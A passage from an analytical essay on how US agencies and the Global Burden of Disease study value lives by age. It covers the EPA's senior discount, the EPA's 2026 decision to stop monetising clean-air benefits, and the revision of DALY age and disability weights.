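Congress went further in January 2004, when it barred agencies from using money from a spending act for that fiscal year to apply values for adult deaths "that differ based on the age of the adult" (section 419). The ban covered benefit estimates under the Clean Air Act and under the executive order that requires agencies to analyse their major rules.

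The ban was narrower than it sounds. The U.S. Congress' *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2004* (2004) combined several spending bills, and its opening provisions limit the words "this Act" to the division in which they appear. Section 419 probably began as Senator Dick Durbin's amendment to the bill that funded the EPA. If so, it did not bind the Department of Transportation, which another division funded. The ban also applied only to money from that act. It covered only adults, so agencies could still give children a higher value.

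In another respect, the ban may have been too broad. A constant VSLY gives a 75-year-old's death a lower value than a 35-year-old's. Section 419, read literally, would forbid this, although OMB had recommended showing such results just four months earlier. An agency could reply that it valued each year of life equally for everyone and that only the number of years left differed.

### Does willingness to pay fall with age?

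The British survey was a poor basis for an American policy. Kniesner and Viscusi point out that incomes, pensions and health insurance differ between the two countries, and that the survey gave a range of estimates, some of them statistically insignificant. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, tried to replicate the result in the United States but found no meaningful difference in willingness to pay by age. It released the study in April 2002, five months before the EPA's technical document for Clear Skies. Jones-Lee later told the Miami Herald, "I certainly wouldn't argue for my 1982 figure."

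Economic theory doesn't settle how willingness to pay for a lower risk of death changes with age. An older person gains fewer years of life from the same reduction in risk, so they should be willing to pay less for it. Economic models imply that if people could borrow freely against future earnings, willingness to pay would be highest at birth and fall from then on. But young adults can't borrow that freely and don't have much to spend. In models that account for this, willingness to pay rises until about age 40 and then falls.

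Aldy and Viscusi looked for this pattern in American wages. Most earlier studies had assumed that every worker in an industry faced the same risk of death, but a 60-year-old in manufacturing is 80 percent more likely to die on the job than a 30-year-old. Older workers have fewer injuries, but their injuries are more often fatal. If a worker earns an extra $500 a year for a job that seems to carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the implied VSL is $5 million. If the worker's real risk is 1.5 in 10,000, the VSL is $3.3 million. Using the industry average therefore overstates older workers' VSL.

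Aldy and Viscusi used separate risks for each age group and found that the VSL in the 1990s peaked among workers aged 25 to 44 and was about half as high among those aged 55 to 62. Part of that gap is a difference between generations, because younger workers could expect higher lifetime incomes. After they corrected for year of birth, the VSL peaked at age 46 and was 35 percent lower at age 62. Aldy and Viscusi would use the uncorrected figures for a policy that saves lives today, but an agency that refuses to value people's lives by their income has a reason to prefer the corrected ones.

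They then applied several methods to the 6,000 deaths that Clear Skies would have prevented among people aged 65 or over:

| Method | Value of deaths prevented (2000 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Same VSL at every age | $37.8 billion |
| EPA's 37 percent discount | $23.8 billion |
| Wage study with average industry risks | $36.0 billion |
| Wage study with risks by age | $22.9 billion |
| Same VSLY at every age | $15.9 billion |

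The best of these wage estimates is very close to the EPA's discounted figure. This suggests that the EPA's figure was roughly consistent with people's willingness to pay, though it doesn't show that the British survey was right. In the last row, a constant VSLY lowers the value of these deaths by 58 percent, much more than the discount Graham had just withdrawn. This may be why he asked in his memo for a larger VSLY for older people.

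However, these wage studies stop at age 62, and most people whom cleaner air saves are older. Aldy and Viscusi had to assume that people over 65 have the same VSL as workers aged 55 to 62, which they think is probably too high. One study of older workers found a VSL of $14 million at ages 61 to 65, but it is hard to take seriously because it also found values of around minus $20 million for people under 50. A survey about asthma treatment, which Kniesner and Viscusi describe, found a VSL between $6 million and $10 million from age 23 to 75, falling to $4.9 million at 85 and $2.3 million at 92. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* calls the evidence on age arguably ambiguous, which seems right for people in their late sixties and seventies, though a decline at very old ages is easier to believe.

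The value of each remaining year also changes with age. Kniesner and Viscusi put the average VSLY at $516,000 in 2022 dollars. It peaks at $686,000 at age 54 and is still higher at 62 than at 39. A constant VSLY therefore undervalues the years of people in their fifties and early sixties.

Viscusi's 2026 range for the value of a year of life is higher, at $600,000 to $800,000 with a 3 percent discount rate. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, estimating the value of a year directly from wages gives larger figures than dividing up a VSL. At Viscusi's values, the life of someone with 20 years left is worth $8.9 million to $11.9 million, not far below the average VSL of $12 million that Kniesner and Viscusi use. For someone with ten years left, the range is $5.1 million to $6.8 million. So even the newest and highest figures imply a discount of more than 37 percent for people near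 the end of their lives and perhaps none for a healthy 65-year-old, and neither matches a single cut at age 70.

### Was the discount defensible?

Others had tried this before the EPA. In 2000 an analysis of tobacco regulations for Canada's health department used a VSL 25 percent lower for people over 65, and in 2001 the European Commission advised its member countries to use a VSL that declines with age. If the EPA had applied the Canadian cut to Clear Skies, it would have valued the deaths prevented among older people at about $28 billion instead of $24 billion. The Canadian cut was smaller than the EPA's but began five years earlier in life. The difference is a sign of how little anyone knew about how large the cut should be or at what age it should start.

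Supporters of an age adjustment reasonably held that saving more years of life is a larger benefit. Ladik's *The Benefits and Costs of Sound Economics* draws on Cass Sunstein's argument that counting years of life treats everyone alike over a lifetime, because the same people gain from it when young and lose when old. On this view, a constant VSLY is fairer than the age weights once used in the DALY, which made a year in old age count for less than a year in early adulthood. Sunstein's argument works best for people who live their whole lives under one rule. Someone who was already 75 in 2002 would have lost under the adjustment without ever having gained from it.

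The economists Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten made the case more bluntly. They imagined a fire chief with one pump who must save either 11 people in a nursing home or 10 toddlers in a nursery, and concluded that the chief should save the toddlers. The Center for Effective Government answered that a real town would have enough pumps for both. That reply avoids the question, because budgets are limited. A better answer is that Clear Skies did not involve that choice, because weaker limits on power plants would have saved money for electricity companies and their customers, and nobody had proposed spending those savings on young children.

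The EPA also applied its discount selectively. Aldy and Viscusi found that workers aged 18 to 24 had a VSL well below that of workers in their thirties, but the EPA did not lower the value for young adults or children. The Cato Institute's *What Are 750,000 Senior COVID Deaths Worth* asks whether a government that lowers the value for the elderly should also lower it for young soldiers. Few people would accept that, and an agency that adjusts for age only where the public might tolerate it is no longer just measuring what people would pay.

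The way the agencies adopted and reported the discount was worse than the principle behind it. OMB is supposed to check the EPA's analysis, but here it supplied the method, so nobody independent was left to check it. The EPA also applied the discount alongside a lower VSL and a lower count of deaths, so readers could not tell from the headline totals how much each choice mattered. The EPA did show the base analysis too, and Clear Skies passed the cost-benefit test under both. But if officials had compared stricter limits with weaker ones, the discount could have made the stricter ones look too expensive.

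### The return of the discount

According to Kniesner and Viscusi, the EPA again assigned lower values to older people's lives in 2022, in its work on the social cost of greenhouse gases, the damage done by each extra tonne of emissions. Deaths make up the largest part of that cost, and many of them are among people over 65. The method divides a VSL of $12.6 million in 2022 dollars by the 38.6 years that a 40-year-old has left, which gives about $326,000 a year. It then multiplies that figure by the years a person has left at each age.

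The results vary far more with age than the values used for Clear Skies. A newborn's life is valued at $24.8 million, a 70-year-old's at $4.8 million and an 80-year-old's at $2.8 million. The values at 70 and 80 are 62 percent and 78 percent below the value at 40. Kniesner and Viscusi object that these figures bear no resemblance to estimates based on wages, and that dividing by undiscounted years values each year at only about three-fifths of what it should be.

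OMB also revised its guidance, Circular A-4, in 2023, for the first time in 20 years. Kniesner and Viscusi counted 14 mentions of children and one of the elderly in the new version. President Trump later rescinded that version, as Viscusi notes in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*.

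## What happened when the EPA stopped valuing cleaner air in dollars?

The senior discount gave some deaths a lower dollar value. In January 2026 the EPA went further and stopped putting any dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine soot (particulate matter under 2.5 micrometres across) and ozone. These had been most of the benefits it claimed for many of its air rules. It made the change in a routine rule on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines, which power plants and pipeline stations use. Nitrogen oxides react in the air to form both pollutants.

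In its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), the EPA wrote that its earlier estimates had often given the public "a false sense of precision", and that the effects had become more uncertain as emissions fell. It said it would count only tons of pollution until it trusted its models enough to put a dollar value on the effects. According to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), an agency email extended this language to every proposal from the air office.

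The EPA described in words the asthma, bronchitis and early deaths that studies link to these pollutants, and it did not say that the rule's benefits were zero. It maintained that it had characterised both the benefits and the costs, as the White House requires. But it still gave costs and fuel savings in dollars, while it quantified the benefits of cleaner air only in tons of pollution. Robinson points out that officials can learn almost nothing about health from tons alone, because the health effects depend on how much of the pollution people breathe.

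### The missing figure for the turbine rule

In November 2024, the EPA estimated the benefits of cutting nitrogen oxides from these turbines at $27 million a year using one set of health studies and $92 million using another. Both estimates were for a much stricter proposal, which would have cut emissions by 2,659 tons in 2032. The final rule cuts them by between 15 and 296 tons that year. Most of the estimated benefits therefore disappeared because the EPA weakened the rule, not because it stopped valuing them in dollars.

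The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024) gives enough detail to estimate what the agency left out in 2026. The EPA multiplied tons of pollution by a dollar value per ton, which it borrowed from industrial boilers because it didn't know where companies would build the turbines. For 2032, the values come to about $25,000 or $86,000 per ton of nitrogen oxides, depending on which studies are used. Most of the difference comes from ozone, for which studies of long-term exposure imply about eight times as much benefit as studies of short-term exposure.

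The final rule tightens the limits for some turbines and loosens them for a new type that is large and efficient. The EPA assumed that companies would build two to four of the new type every five years. The equipment that removes nitrogen oxides also leaks some ammonia, which forms soot. With the 2024 values, the effects in 2032 look roughly like this:

| | Two efficient turbines | Four efficient turbines |
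|---|---|---|
| Cut in nitrogen oxides | 296 tons | 15 tons |
| Health gain from that cut | $7 million or $26 million | $0.4 million or $1.3 million |
| Health loss from 54 tons of ammonia | $6 million or $12 million | $6 million or $12 million |
| Net effect on health | gain of $1 million or $13 million | loss of $6 million or $11 million |

The ammonia figure is probably too high, since the EPA expects many companies to comply without that equipment. Still, the rule might make people's health worse. In the four-turbine case, industry saves about $12 million a year at a 3 percent discount rate but under $5 million at 7 percent, so the health loss could outweigh the savings. These sums are small for a federal rule, but readers of the EPA's 2026 analysis could not tell whether the savings exceeded the health loss.

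### The value nobody has to state

An official who compares a cost in dollars with a benefit that has no price still has to decide whether the benefit is worth the cost. That decision implies a value:

implied value per death prevented = cost of the rule ÷ deaths it prevents

Take the national soot standard that the EPA tightened in 2024. Robinson reports that the agency expected it to prevent at least 2,000 deaths in 2032, at a cost of about $590 million. That is $295,000 per death. An official who keeps the standard is treating a prevented death, along with the illnesses prevented with it, as worth at least $295,000. An official who scraps it to save the money is treating it as worth less than that, under 3 percent of the EPA's VSL of $10.7 million. (The law forbids the EPA to consider costs when it sets this particular standard, so the example is only an illustration.)

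Without the VSL in the analysis, the second official can call the standard too expensive without stating a value or explaining the gap. The same official could reject this standard and approve another rule that costs $5 million per death prevented, and no figure in either analysis would show the conflict.

Doubts about the value of a statistical life (VSL) don't make the EPA's decision easier to defend. At $10.7 million per death, the soot standard would cover its cost by preventing 55 deaths. At $1.34 million, the lowest of the 26 estimates behind the EPA's figure, it would need to prevent about 440, still far fewer than the 2,000 it was expected to prevent. An agency that distrusted its VSL could publish break-even figures like these, as homeland security officials do. But readers can't judge those figures without an estimate of how many deaths a rule would prevent, and the EPA has stopped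 publishing those estimates too.

### Is uncertainty a reason to leave the figure out?

The fullest reply to the EPA is Hubbell and Krupnick's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026), published by Resources for the Future. Most of their points are sound, although they are not neutral. Bryan Hubbell led the EPA team that developed the agency's software for estimating these benefits, and Alan Krupnick has spent years estimating the VSL.

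They deny that the EPA used to hide its uncertainty. Its software produces a central figure and a probability distribution for each estimate, and the agency reran its calculations with different assumptions. When it couldn't say which of two studies was more likely to be right, it reported both results. Robinson argues that even a wide range is useful. Suppose the benefits of a rule lie between $500 million and $1 billion. If the rule costs $300 million, the benefits exceed the cost throughout the range, so the uncertainty doesn't matter. If it costs $700 million, officials know that the decision depends on which estimate they believe.

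The EPA's *Proposal to Strengthen the New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2024) does not seem to have presented its net benefits with false precision. It estimated them at minus $8 million a year by one method and plus $46 million by the other, and warned readers not to treat the two figures as lower and upper bounds.

The EPA has a better case against its own publicity. Its press release on the soot standard, which Hubbell and Krupnick quote to show how useful these analyses are, promised "as much as $77" in health benefits for every dollar spent and gave no lower figure. The agency is also right that values per ton are crude. In a test of five scenarios, its per-ton estimates for soot came within 30 percent of full air-quality modelling in four and within 60 percent in the fifth, and such shortcuts did worse for nitrogen oxides than for some other pollutants.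 An error of 60 percent is a good reason to give a wide range or use a better model, but a poor reason to leave out the dollar value, because many readers will take a blank as zero.

Compliance costs are uncertain too, because nobody knows in advance how cheaply companies will learn to meet the rule. Hubbell and Krupnick found that the EPA's turbine analysis had six lines on this uncertainty and that the agency didn't try to quantify it. If uncertainty was reason enough to drop the dollar value of cleaner air, the EPA should have dropped its cost figures as well.

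The agency also questioned whether cutting soot has measurable benefits in places that already meet the national standard. Hubbell and Krupnick answer that the standard is a policy choice, not a level below which soot is harmless. When the EPA set it at 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024, it cited evidence that the risk of death falls in a straight line as soot falls, with no safe threshold, though it was less certain about the shape of that line below 8 micrograms. The EPA used to handle this doubt by reporting the benefits above and below the standard separately. It says it may do so again, and it could have done so in January.

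Their defence of the VSL is the weakest part of their argument. They rely mostly on how many people have studied, reviewed and used it, including a recent OECD review of 277 studies from 49 countries. Long use doesn't show that a number is right, and the published estimates vary enormously. The break-even figures for the soot standard are a stronger argument, because it holds even if the VSL is very low.

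### Did soot justify too many other rules?

Industry has long complained that the EPA uses the benefits of reducing soot to justify rules about something else. The EPA similarly noted in January that reductions in soot and ozone accounted for most or all of the monetised benefits of many rules that did not regulate either.

The usual example is the 2012 rule on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports the EPA's estimate that the rule would cost nearly $10 billion a year. The EPA valued the benefits of reducing the toxic pollutants at $4 million to $6 million, and the benefits of removing soot with the same equipment at $37 billion to $90 billion.

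Hubbell and Krupnick reply that an analysis should count every effect of a rule, good or bad, whether or not officials intended it. For example, Congress lowered the national speed limit to 55 miles per hour in 1974 to save fuel, which also reduced road deaths. Counting every effect can also weaken the case for a rule. When the EPA assessed its limits on cement plants, it counted as a harm the carbon dioxide from the extra electricity the plants would use.

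They are right that a death from soot counts the same whichever rule prevents it. The more serious complaint is that if nearly all the benefit of a mercury rule comes from reducing soot, a rule aimed directly at soot might deliver it at lower cost. Comparing the mercury rule only with no rule won't show this. To find out, officials would have to compare more options, which requires estimating the health benefits of each.

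### The $1.3 trillion in savings

On 12 February 2026 the EPA used the new approach in a much bigger rule than the one for turbines, revoking its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public and, with it, every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. The EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) claims savings of over $1.3 trillion from 2027 to 2055, about $1.1 trillion from cheaper vehicles and $200 billion from chargers and related equipment that people would not have to buy. In the rule, the agency repeated that it no longer puts a dollar value on the benefits of less soot and ozone.

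The $1.3 trillion is a gross figure that leaves out the extra fuel and maintenance drivers will pay for, as FactCheck.org explains in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*. The EPA estimated those costs in four scenarios. In the one that uses the government's central forecast of fuel prices and counts fuel savings over a vehicle's whole life, they come to almost $1.5 trillion, so the repeal costs Americans a net $180 billion before counting any harm to health or the climate.

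Most of the other scenarios show a net saving. They assume cheaper oil, count only the first 2.5 years of fuel savings, or both. The 2.5-year limit comes from evidence that car buyers will pay extra for only about that much saved fuel. Buyers may be underestimating what they would save, in which case an analyst should count all the savings. Or they may dislike something else about efficient cars, which would offset the savings. In half of its scenarios, the EPA assumed that such drawbacks cancel out all the fuel savings after the first 2.5 years. It told FactCheck.org that it had not picked scenarios "to suit a narrative", but it continued to publicise the $1.3 trillion figure.

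Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) re-estimates the costs and benefits of the repeal for cars and other light vehicles up to 2050. In its model, consumers lose $170 billion because higher fuel bills outweigh lower vehicle prices, while manufacturers gain $864 billion in profit. The extra greenhouse gases cause $1.4 trillion in damage. The net loss is $710 billion, not counting harm from dirtier air. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) reports a similar net loss of $670 billion after the EPA's assumptions and accounting errors are corrected.

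In the Resources for the Future model, whether the repeal produces a net gain depends on whether climate damage is counted. Without it, the net gain is about $690 billion, because manufacturers gain far more than consumers lose. The EPA left climate damage out, arguing that the effect on global temperature would be small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. It also left out the dollar value of the health benefits from less soot, which it had put at $200 billion in 2024, but counting those benefits alone would not cancel the gain. Climate damage was therefore the largest omission in this rule, though the EPA cited uncertainty to defend both.

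Restoring the missing figures would not settle the dispute over vehicle emissions standards. Since 2000, administrations have tightened, loosened and now scrapped the standards, and each claimed that a cost-benefit analysis supported its decision. *Correcting the Logic Behind the 2026 US Vehicle Emissions Standard Rollback* attributes the contradictions to selective assumptions and inconsistent readings of the evidence. Publishing the figures did not stop officials from choosing convenient assumptions, but it let outsiders find those assumptions and redo the calculations.

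In September the EPA signed a repeal of key limits on carbon from power plants and claimed another $310 billion in savings (Jones, *EPA Emissions Repeal*, 2026). By October it was claiming more than $1.6 trillion in savings from its deregulation overall (WMAL, *EPA Says It Saved $1.6 Trillion in Deregulation*, 2026). That is about the sum of its vehicle and power plant claims. The law professor Dan Farber called the claimed savings "a house of cards" in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (2026).

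### Could a court bring the figures back?

A lawsuit over the missing figures would be unlikely to succeed. Presidents have required these analyses by executive order, and the current order states that it gives nobody a right to sue. The Clean Air Act rarely requires a comparison of costs and benefits. For turbines, the EPA must choose the best proven technology after considering its cost, and a federal appeals court held in 1973 that this does not require a quantified cost-benefit analysis. The law firm Arnold & Porter concludes that the January change did not affect the legal basis for the turbine limits. It adds that an agency repealing a rule might prefer no comparison to one in which the lost health benefits exceed the savings.

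The best precedent for challengers is *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). The Supreme Court ruled that the EPA had wrongly refused to consider costs when it decided to regulate mercury from power plants. Justice Scalia wrote that no regulation is appropriate "if it does significantly more harm than good", a principle that could also apply to a repeal. But the Court declined to require a formal analysis that puts a dollar value on each effect. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, said in remarks republished by his law firm, Bracewell (2026), that agencies must consider both costs and benefits but that courts have not said how.

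A court could still find the EPA's reasons for the change arbitrary, especially since the agency kept its uncertain cost figures. Judges have less reason to examine the arithmetic in the vehicle repeal, because the EPA argues that the Clean Air Act never allowed it to regulate vehicles' greenhouse gases to address climate change. A court could accept or reject that argument without considering the $1.3 trillion.

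## Why did the global burden of disease study weight years by age, and then stop?

The EPA justified its senior discount by what older people would supposedly pay. The researchers who created the disability-adjusted life year (DALY) also gave less weight to old people's years, but their reason was that other people depend on adults in mid-life. They introduced the measure in the first Global Burden of Disease study, part of the World Bank's *World Development Report* for 1993. According to IHME, one motive for the study was that the deaths claimed by campaigners against particular diseases added up to far more than the actual total. A common measure that the campaigners didn't control was supposed to stop this. But its designers had to decide how much a year counts at each age, and the study dropped the weights they chose in less than twenty years.

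### The original weights

The study multiplied each year of healthy life lost by an age weight:

age weight = 0.1658 × age × e^(−0.04 × age)

The weight peaks at age 25, where the slope of this curve, 0.1658 × e^(−0.04 × age) × (1 − 0.04 × age), is zero. IHME gives the peak as 22, which doesn't fit the formula. A year lived at age 25 counts as 1.52 years, a year at age 5 as 0.68 and a year at age 70 as 0.71. Only years lived between the ages of about 9 and 55 count as more than one year.

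*Calculating disability-adjusted-life-years lost (DALYs) in discrete-time* explains that the researchers chose the constant 0.1658 so that the world's total DALYs in 1990 would be the same with and without age weights. The constant doesn't affect how one age compares with another. The formula gives a weight of zero at birth, so an analyst who works in whole years would give a baby's first year no weight. The paper suggests using the middle of each year instead, which gives the first year a weight of 0.08.

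The study also discounted future years at 3 percent a year, so a year of life 20 years away counted as about 0.55 of a present year. The table below combines the two adjustments for women. The life expectancy of 82.5 years is the study's standard for a newborn girl, and the other two are round figures for illustration.

| Age at death | Years left | After discounting | After discounting and age weights |
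|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5 | 30.5 | 33.1 |
| 20 | 63 | 28.3 | 35.2 |
| 70 | 16 | 12.7 | 7.4 |

Without weighting or discounting, the newborn loses about 30 percent more years than the 20-year-old. With both adjustments, the newborn loses slightly less. The age weights also cut the 70-year-old's loss by about two-fifths, on top of the discounting. Readers could not see any of this in a headline total. Schroeder points out in *Value choices in summary measures of population health* that the 28 million lost years of life the 1990 study attributed to malaria were a weighted total, not the number of actual years lost.

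### Do more people depend on a 25-year-old?

The health economist Christopher Murray, who led the study, wrote in *Quantifying the burden of disease* (1994) that the age weights reflect the dependence of the young and the elderly on adults. If a mother of small children falls ill, her children suffer too, but a count of her own lost health leaves that out. Murray and a colleague later argued that the well-being of some age groups is "instrumental in making society flourish".

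Anand and Hanson (1997), in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, found the implications of both age weights and discounting unacceptable. The dependence argument is hard to confine to age. People also depend more on a nurse than on a man living off his investments, and more on parents than on people without children. Murray justified the age weights by a person's usefulness to others, but he would not have weighted any of these other differences, because he held that only age and sex, apart from a person's state of health, should affect the burden. He described this as egalitarian.

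A defender of age weights could borrow Sunstein's argument for counting life years, which is that the same people gain at one age and lose at another. This isn't true of weights based on income or occupation. The argument is a decent reason to tolerate unequal weights by age, but it doesn't justify a peak at 25.

The argument for discounting was better. Suppose a health service can avert one DALY for $1,000, and the price stays the same. If it invests the $1,000 for a year at 3 percent, it can avert 1.03 DALYs next year, and more the year after. Without discounting future health, it should always wait. Murray had a similar worry, that people alive now might have to sacrifice too much for future generations. But this argument is about when to spend money, and the study measures how much illness there is. Anand and Hanson complained more generally that the DALY's supporters did not separate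 measuring the burden of disease from allocating resources, which needs different information.

### Trading healthy people against disabled people

In 1993, a panel of experts set the study's first disability weights by sorting conditions into six classes, with weights from 0.096 to 0.920. For the full version of the study in 1996, small groups of health professionals set the weights using a method called the person trade-off. *The evolution of the disability-adjusted life year (DALY)* (Chen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2015) describes the method's two exercises. The first compares extending the lives of healthy people with extending the lives of people who have some condition, and the second compares it with improving those people's health.

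Take blindness. In the life-extension exercise, an expert says how many blind people, N, a programme would have to keep alive for a year to match one that keeps 1,000 healthy people alive for a year. In the cure exercise, the expert says how many blind people, M, a programme would have to cure for a year to match it. Each answer implies a disability weight:

weight from life extension = 1 − 1,000 ÷ N

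weight from cure = 1,000 ÷ M

Suppose an expert thinks that a blind person's life is as much worth saving as anyone else's, and so answers 1,000 in the life-extension exercise. That answer implies a weight of 0, as if blindness were no loss of health. But the same expert also thinks that curing 5,000 people of blindness would match saving the 1,000, which implies a weight of 0.2. The protocol asked panel members to reconcile such answers. This expert would have to either keep the 0.2 and agree that it takes 1,250 blind people to match 1,000 healthy ones, or keep valuing the lives equally and say that no number of cures could match saving the 1,000 lives.

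The expert's first pair of answers is coherent, since many people believe both that curing blindness does a lot of good and that blind people have an equal claim to rescue. These beliefs conflict only if a single weight has to explain both, as it does in the DALY. Chen and colleagues report critics' complaint that the exercises forced panel members to express discriminatory attitudes towards disabled people. Requiring panel members to reconcile their answers strengthens that complaint, because objectors had to give up either the principle of equal claims or the value they placed on a cure. The World Health Organization (WHO) was still using a weight of 0.60 for blindness in its 2004 estimates, which treats 1,000 healthy people as equivalent to 2,500 blind people.

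The panels valued 22 conditions this way and then placed several hundred others by comparison. According to the forum post *Disability Weights*, nine other groups of experts repeated the exercise, and their average answers correlated well with those of the main panel in Geneva. An American study, *The burden of disease and injury in the United States 1996*, put the same questions to 35 volunteers, many of them from government health agencies. These exercises show that health professionals who follow the same protocol tend to agree with each other. The weights applied to everyone, but *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* points out that most of the original panel came from rich countries.

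### The 2010 revision

The next full version, for 2010, dropped both the age weights and the discounting. IHME says this followed criticism and consultation with philosophers, ethicists and economists. Anand and Reddy (2019), in *The Construction of the DALY*, suggest that Anand and Hanson's criticisms were the reason, though Anand is not a neutral source on the influence of his own work. The reference life expectancy at birth also rose to 86. A death at birth now counts as 86 lost years and a death at 20 as 66, whereas under the old formula the two counted almost equally.

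The researchers also asked the public instead of the experts. Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people in different states of health and said which was healthier, without having to decide whom to save.

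Answers of that kind can rank 220 health states and roughly show the distances between them, because the more people agree on which of two people is healthier, the further apart the two states must be. But the answers can't show how any state compares with death. For that, the researchers used a separate set of questions in which people compared the health benefits of programmes that save lives with those of programmes that prevent disease. They asked these questions only online and covered 30 of the states. The online respondents were self-selected, 44 percent were American, and 93 percent had been to college or the equivalent. So the new method used its least representative sample to set the trade-off between death and disability, which had been the most contested part of the old method. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people in different countries would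 make that trade-off in the same way.

Some of the results were strange. Complete hearing loss got a weight of 0.033, which makes 30 years of it equal to one year of life lost. Mild chronic neck pain got 0.101, three times as much. Losing one arm got 0.130, but losing both arms, with treatment, got 0.044. The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.195.

Part of the problem was how the health states were described. In a follow-up paper, *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (2015), Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues reworded 30 of the descriptions and surveyed another 30,660 people in four European countries. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 once its description mentioned social isolation, and the weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 once its description mentioned incontinence. The first change adds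 182,000 DALYs a year for every million people with complete hearing loss, without any change in their hearing. The programme comparisons did not seem to produce valid answers in the European surveys, so the researchers kept the link to death from the earlier online sample.

Bigger samples haven't fixed the problem. A Chinese survey of 468,541 people used the same method. Hampton, Haigh and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to the editor*, noticed that its weights rate complete hearing loss as less disabling than severe hearing loss, and tuberculosis with HIV as less disabling than tuberculosis without it.

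Salomon and colleagues concluded much more confidently in 2012 that people everywhere largely share the same view of health. Each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. This is good evidence that people rank short descriptions similarly, but weaker evidence that a condition is equally bad everywhere, because the descriptions left out most of what varies from place to place. The researchers themselves say that brevity may have exaggerated the agreement. Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues ran a similar survey in Lavender Hill, a poor part of Cape Town, and got significantly different weights from the global ones (*Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, 2016).

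### Is the DALY now just a description?

The study's leaders justified dropping the age weights by calling the DALY "a strict summary measure of population health". A common reply is that equal weights are a value judgement too, because they give a year at 90 the same value as a year at 20.

Schroeder thinks the DALY is full of value judgements, but rejects the argument that counting all years equally is one of them. Someone who compares flats by floor area isn't claiming that a square metre of cupboard is worth as much as a square metre of kitchen. They make that judgement only if they then choose a flat on floor area alone. In the same way, a researcher can count lost years without any view on which years matter most. This seems right for the researcher, but a health minister who funds whatever averts the most DALYs does treat all years as equally valuable, and the study is meant for ministers.

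Other choices are harder to defend as mere counting. To calculate the years lost to a death, the study applies one life expectancy to the whole world rather than estimating how long the person would otherwise have lived. Murray rejected such estimates because they would make the death of a 40-year-old woman in Kigali count for less than the death of a woman the same age in Paris. The choice is attractive, but he made it because the factual answer seemed unfair.

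It can also change which disease looks worse. Anand and Reddy compare the death of one baby boy with the deaths of two men aged 40:

| Life table | One death at birth | Two deaths at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| South African men, 2016 | 60.2 years | 55.2 years |
| Global Burden of Disease standard, 2016 | 86.6 years | 94.4 years |

A disease that kills the baby is the greater burden under South Africa's own life table, but a disease that kills the two men is the greater burden under the global standard. A South African official who wants to know how many years a programme will add should use the local table. Someone comparing the health of South Africans with what is possible elsewhere should use the global one. The study publishes one set of DALYs, and people use it for both purposes.

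The 2010 version also gave men and women the same life expectancy, whereas the original had given women 2.5 more years. The stated justification was that society has no reason to have "lower aspirations for health for males than females". Anand and Reddy object that women live longer partly for biological reasons, so a shared standard understates what women lose when they die. Biologists' estimates of how much of the gap is biological can't settle whether men's shorter lives should count as a burden of disease.

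The decision to measure "health loss" instead of the loss of welfare may explain the result for deafness. Salomon and colleagues hoped that health would vary less between societies than welfare, which depends on things like insurance and support from other people. But a sensible person asked who is healthier might well say that a deaf man is about as healthy as anyone else. The weight of 0.033 could then be a fair answer to the survey's question and still a bad guide to whether a government should pay for hearing aids. When the researchers raised the weight by mentioning isolation, they brought back some of the welfare they had set out to exclude, because isolation depends partly on how other people treat the deaf man.

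Even the ranking of diseases depends on how they are grouped. Schroeder notes that the 2010 study listed cancers by site, so the highest-ranked, lung cancer, came 22nd. As a single group, cancers would have come first. The stated basis for the grouping was the conditions' significance for public health programmes, which is a judgement about what those programmes are for.

IHME is fairly open about this. Its guide to the 2010 study has a section on the "egalitarian values" behind the approach, starting with the principle that everyone should live a long life in full health. Describing the DALY in terms of those values is better than calling it a "strict summary measure", because the revision removed two value judgements that many people disliked but kept several others that most people like or haven't noticed.

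*A scoping review of burden of disease studies estimating disability-adjusted life years* records that the early studies gave results both with and without age weights and discounting, so readers could see how much difference those choices made. Readers get no similar comparison for using a local life table or a different description of deafness.

### Current practice

The latest round, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), still uses neither age weights nor discounting. The WHO's global health estimates now leave out both, and most other researchers have followed. *Burden of infectious disease studies in Europe and the United Kingdom* found that 77 percent of the studies it reviewed used neither, 17 percent used at least one, and the rest didn't report whether they used them.

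People still discount DALYs when they use them to make spending decisions. The WHO's guidance on cost-effectiveness recommends a rate of 3 percent, and researchers who want to suit all readers calculate results both with and without discounting. *The cost-effectiveness of small-quantity lipid-based nutrient supplements for prevention of child death*, a study of food supplements for young children in Uganda, gives results at both zero and 3 percent. Using a different rate for spending decisions is reasonable, because the case for discounting was always about spending, but it makes a big difference to programmes for children. If a supplement saves a child who then lives another 80 years, it averts 80 DALYs at a rate of zero and about 30 at 3 percent.

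## Does the QALY count disabled people's lives for less?

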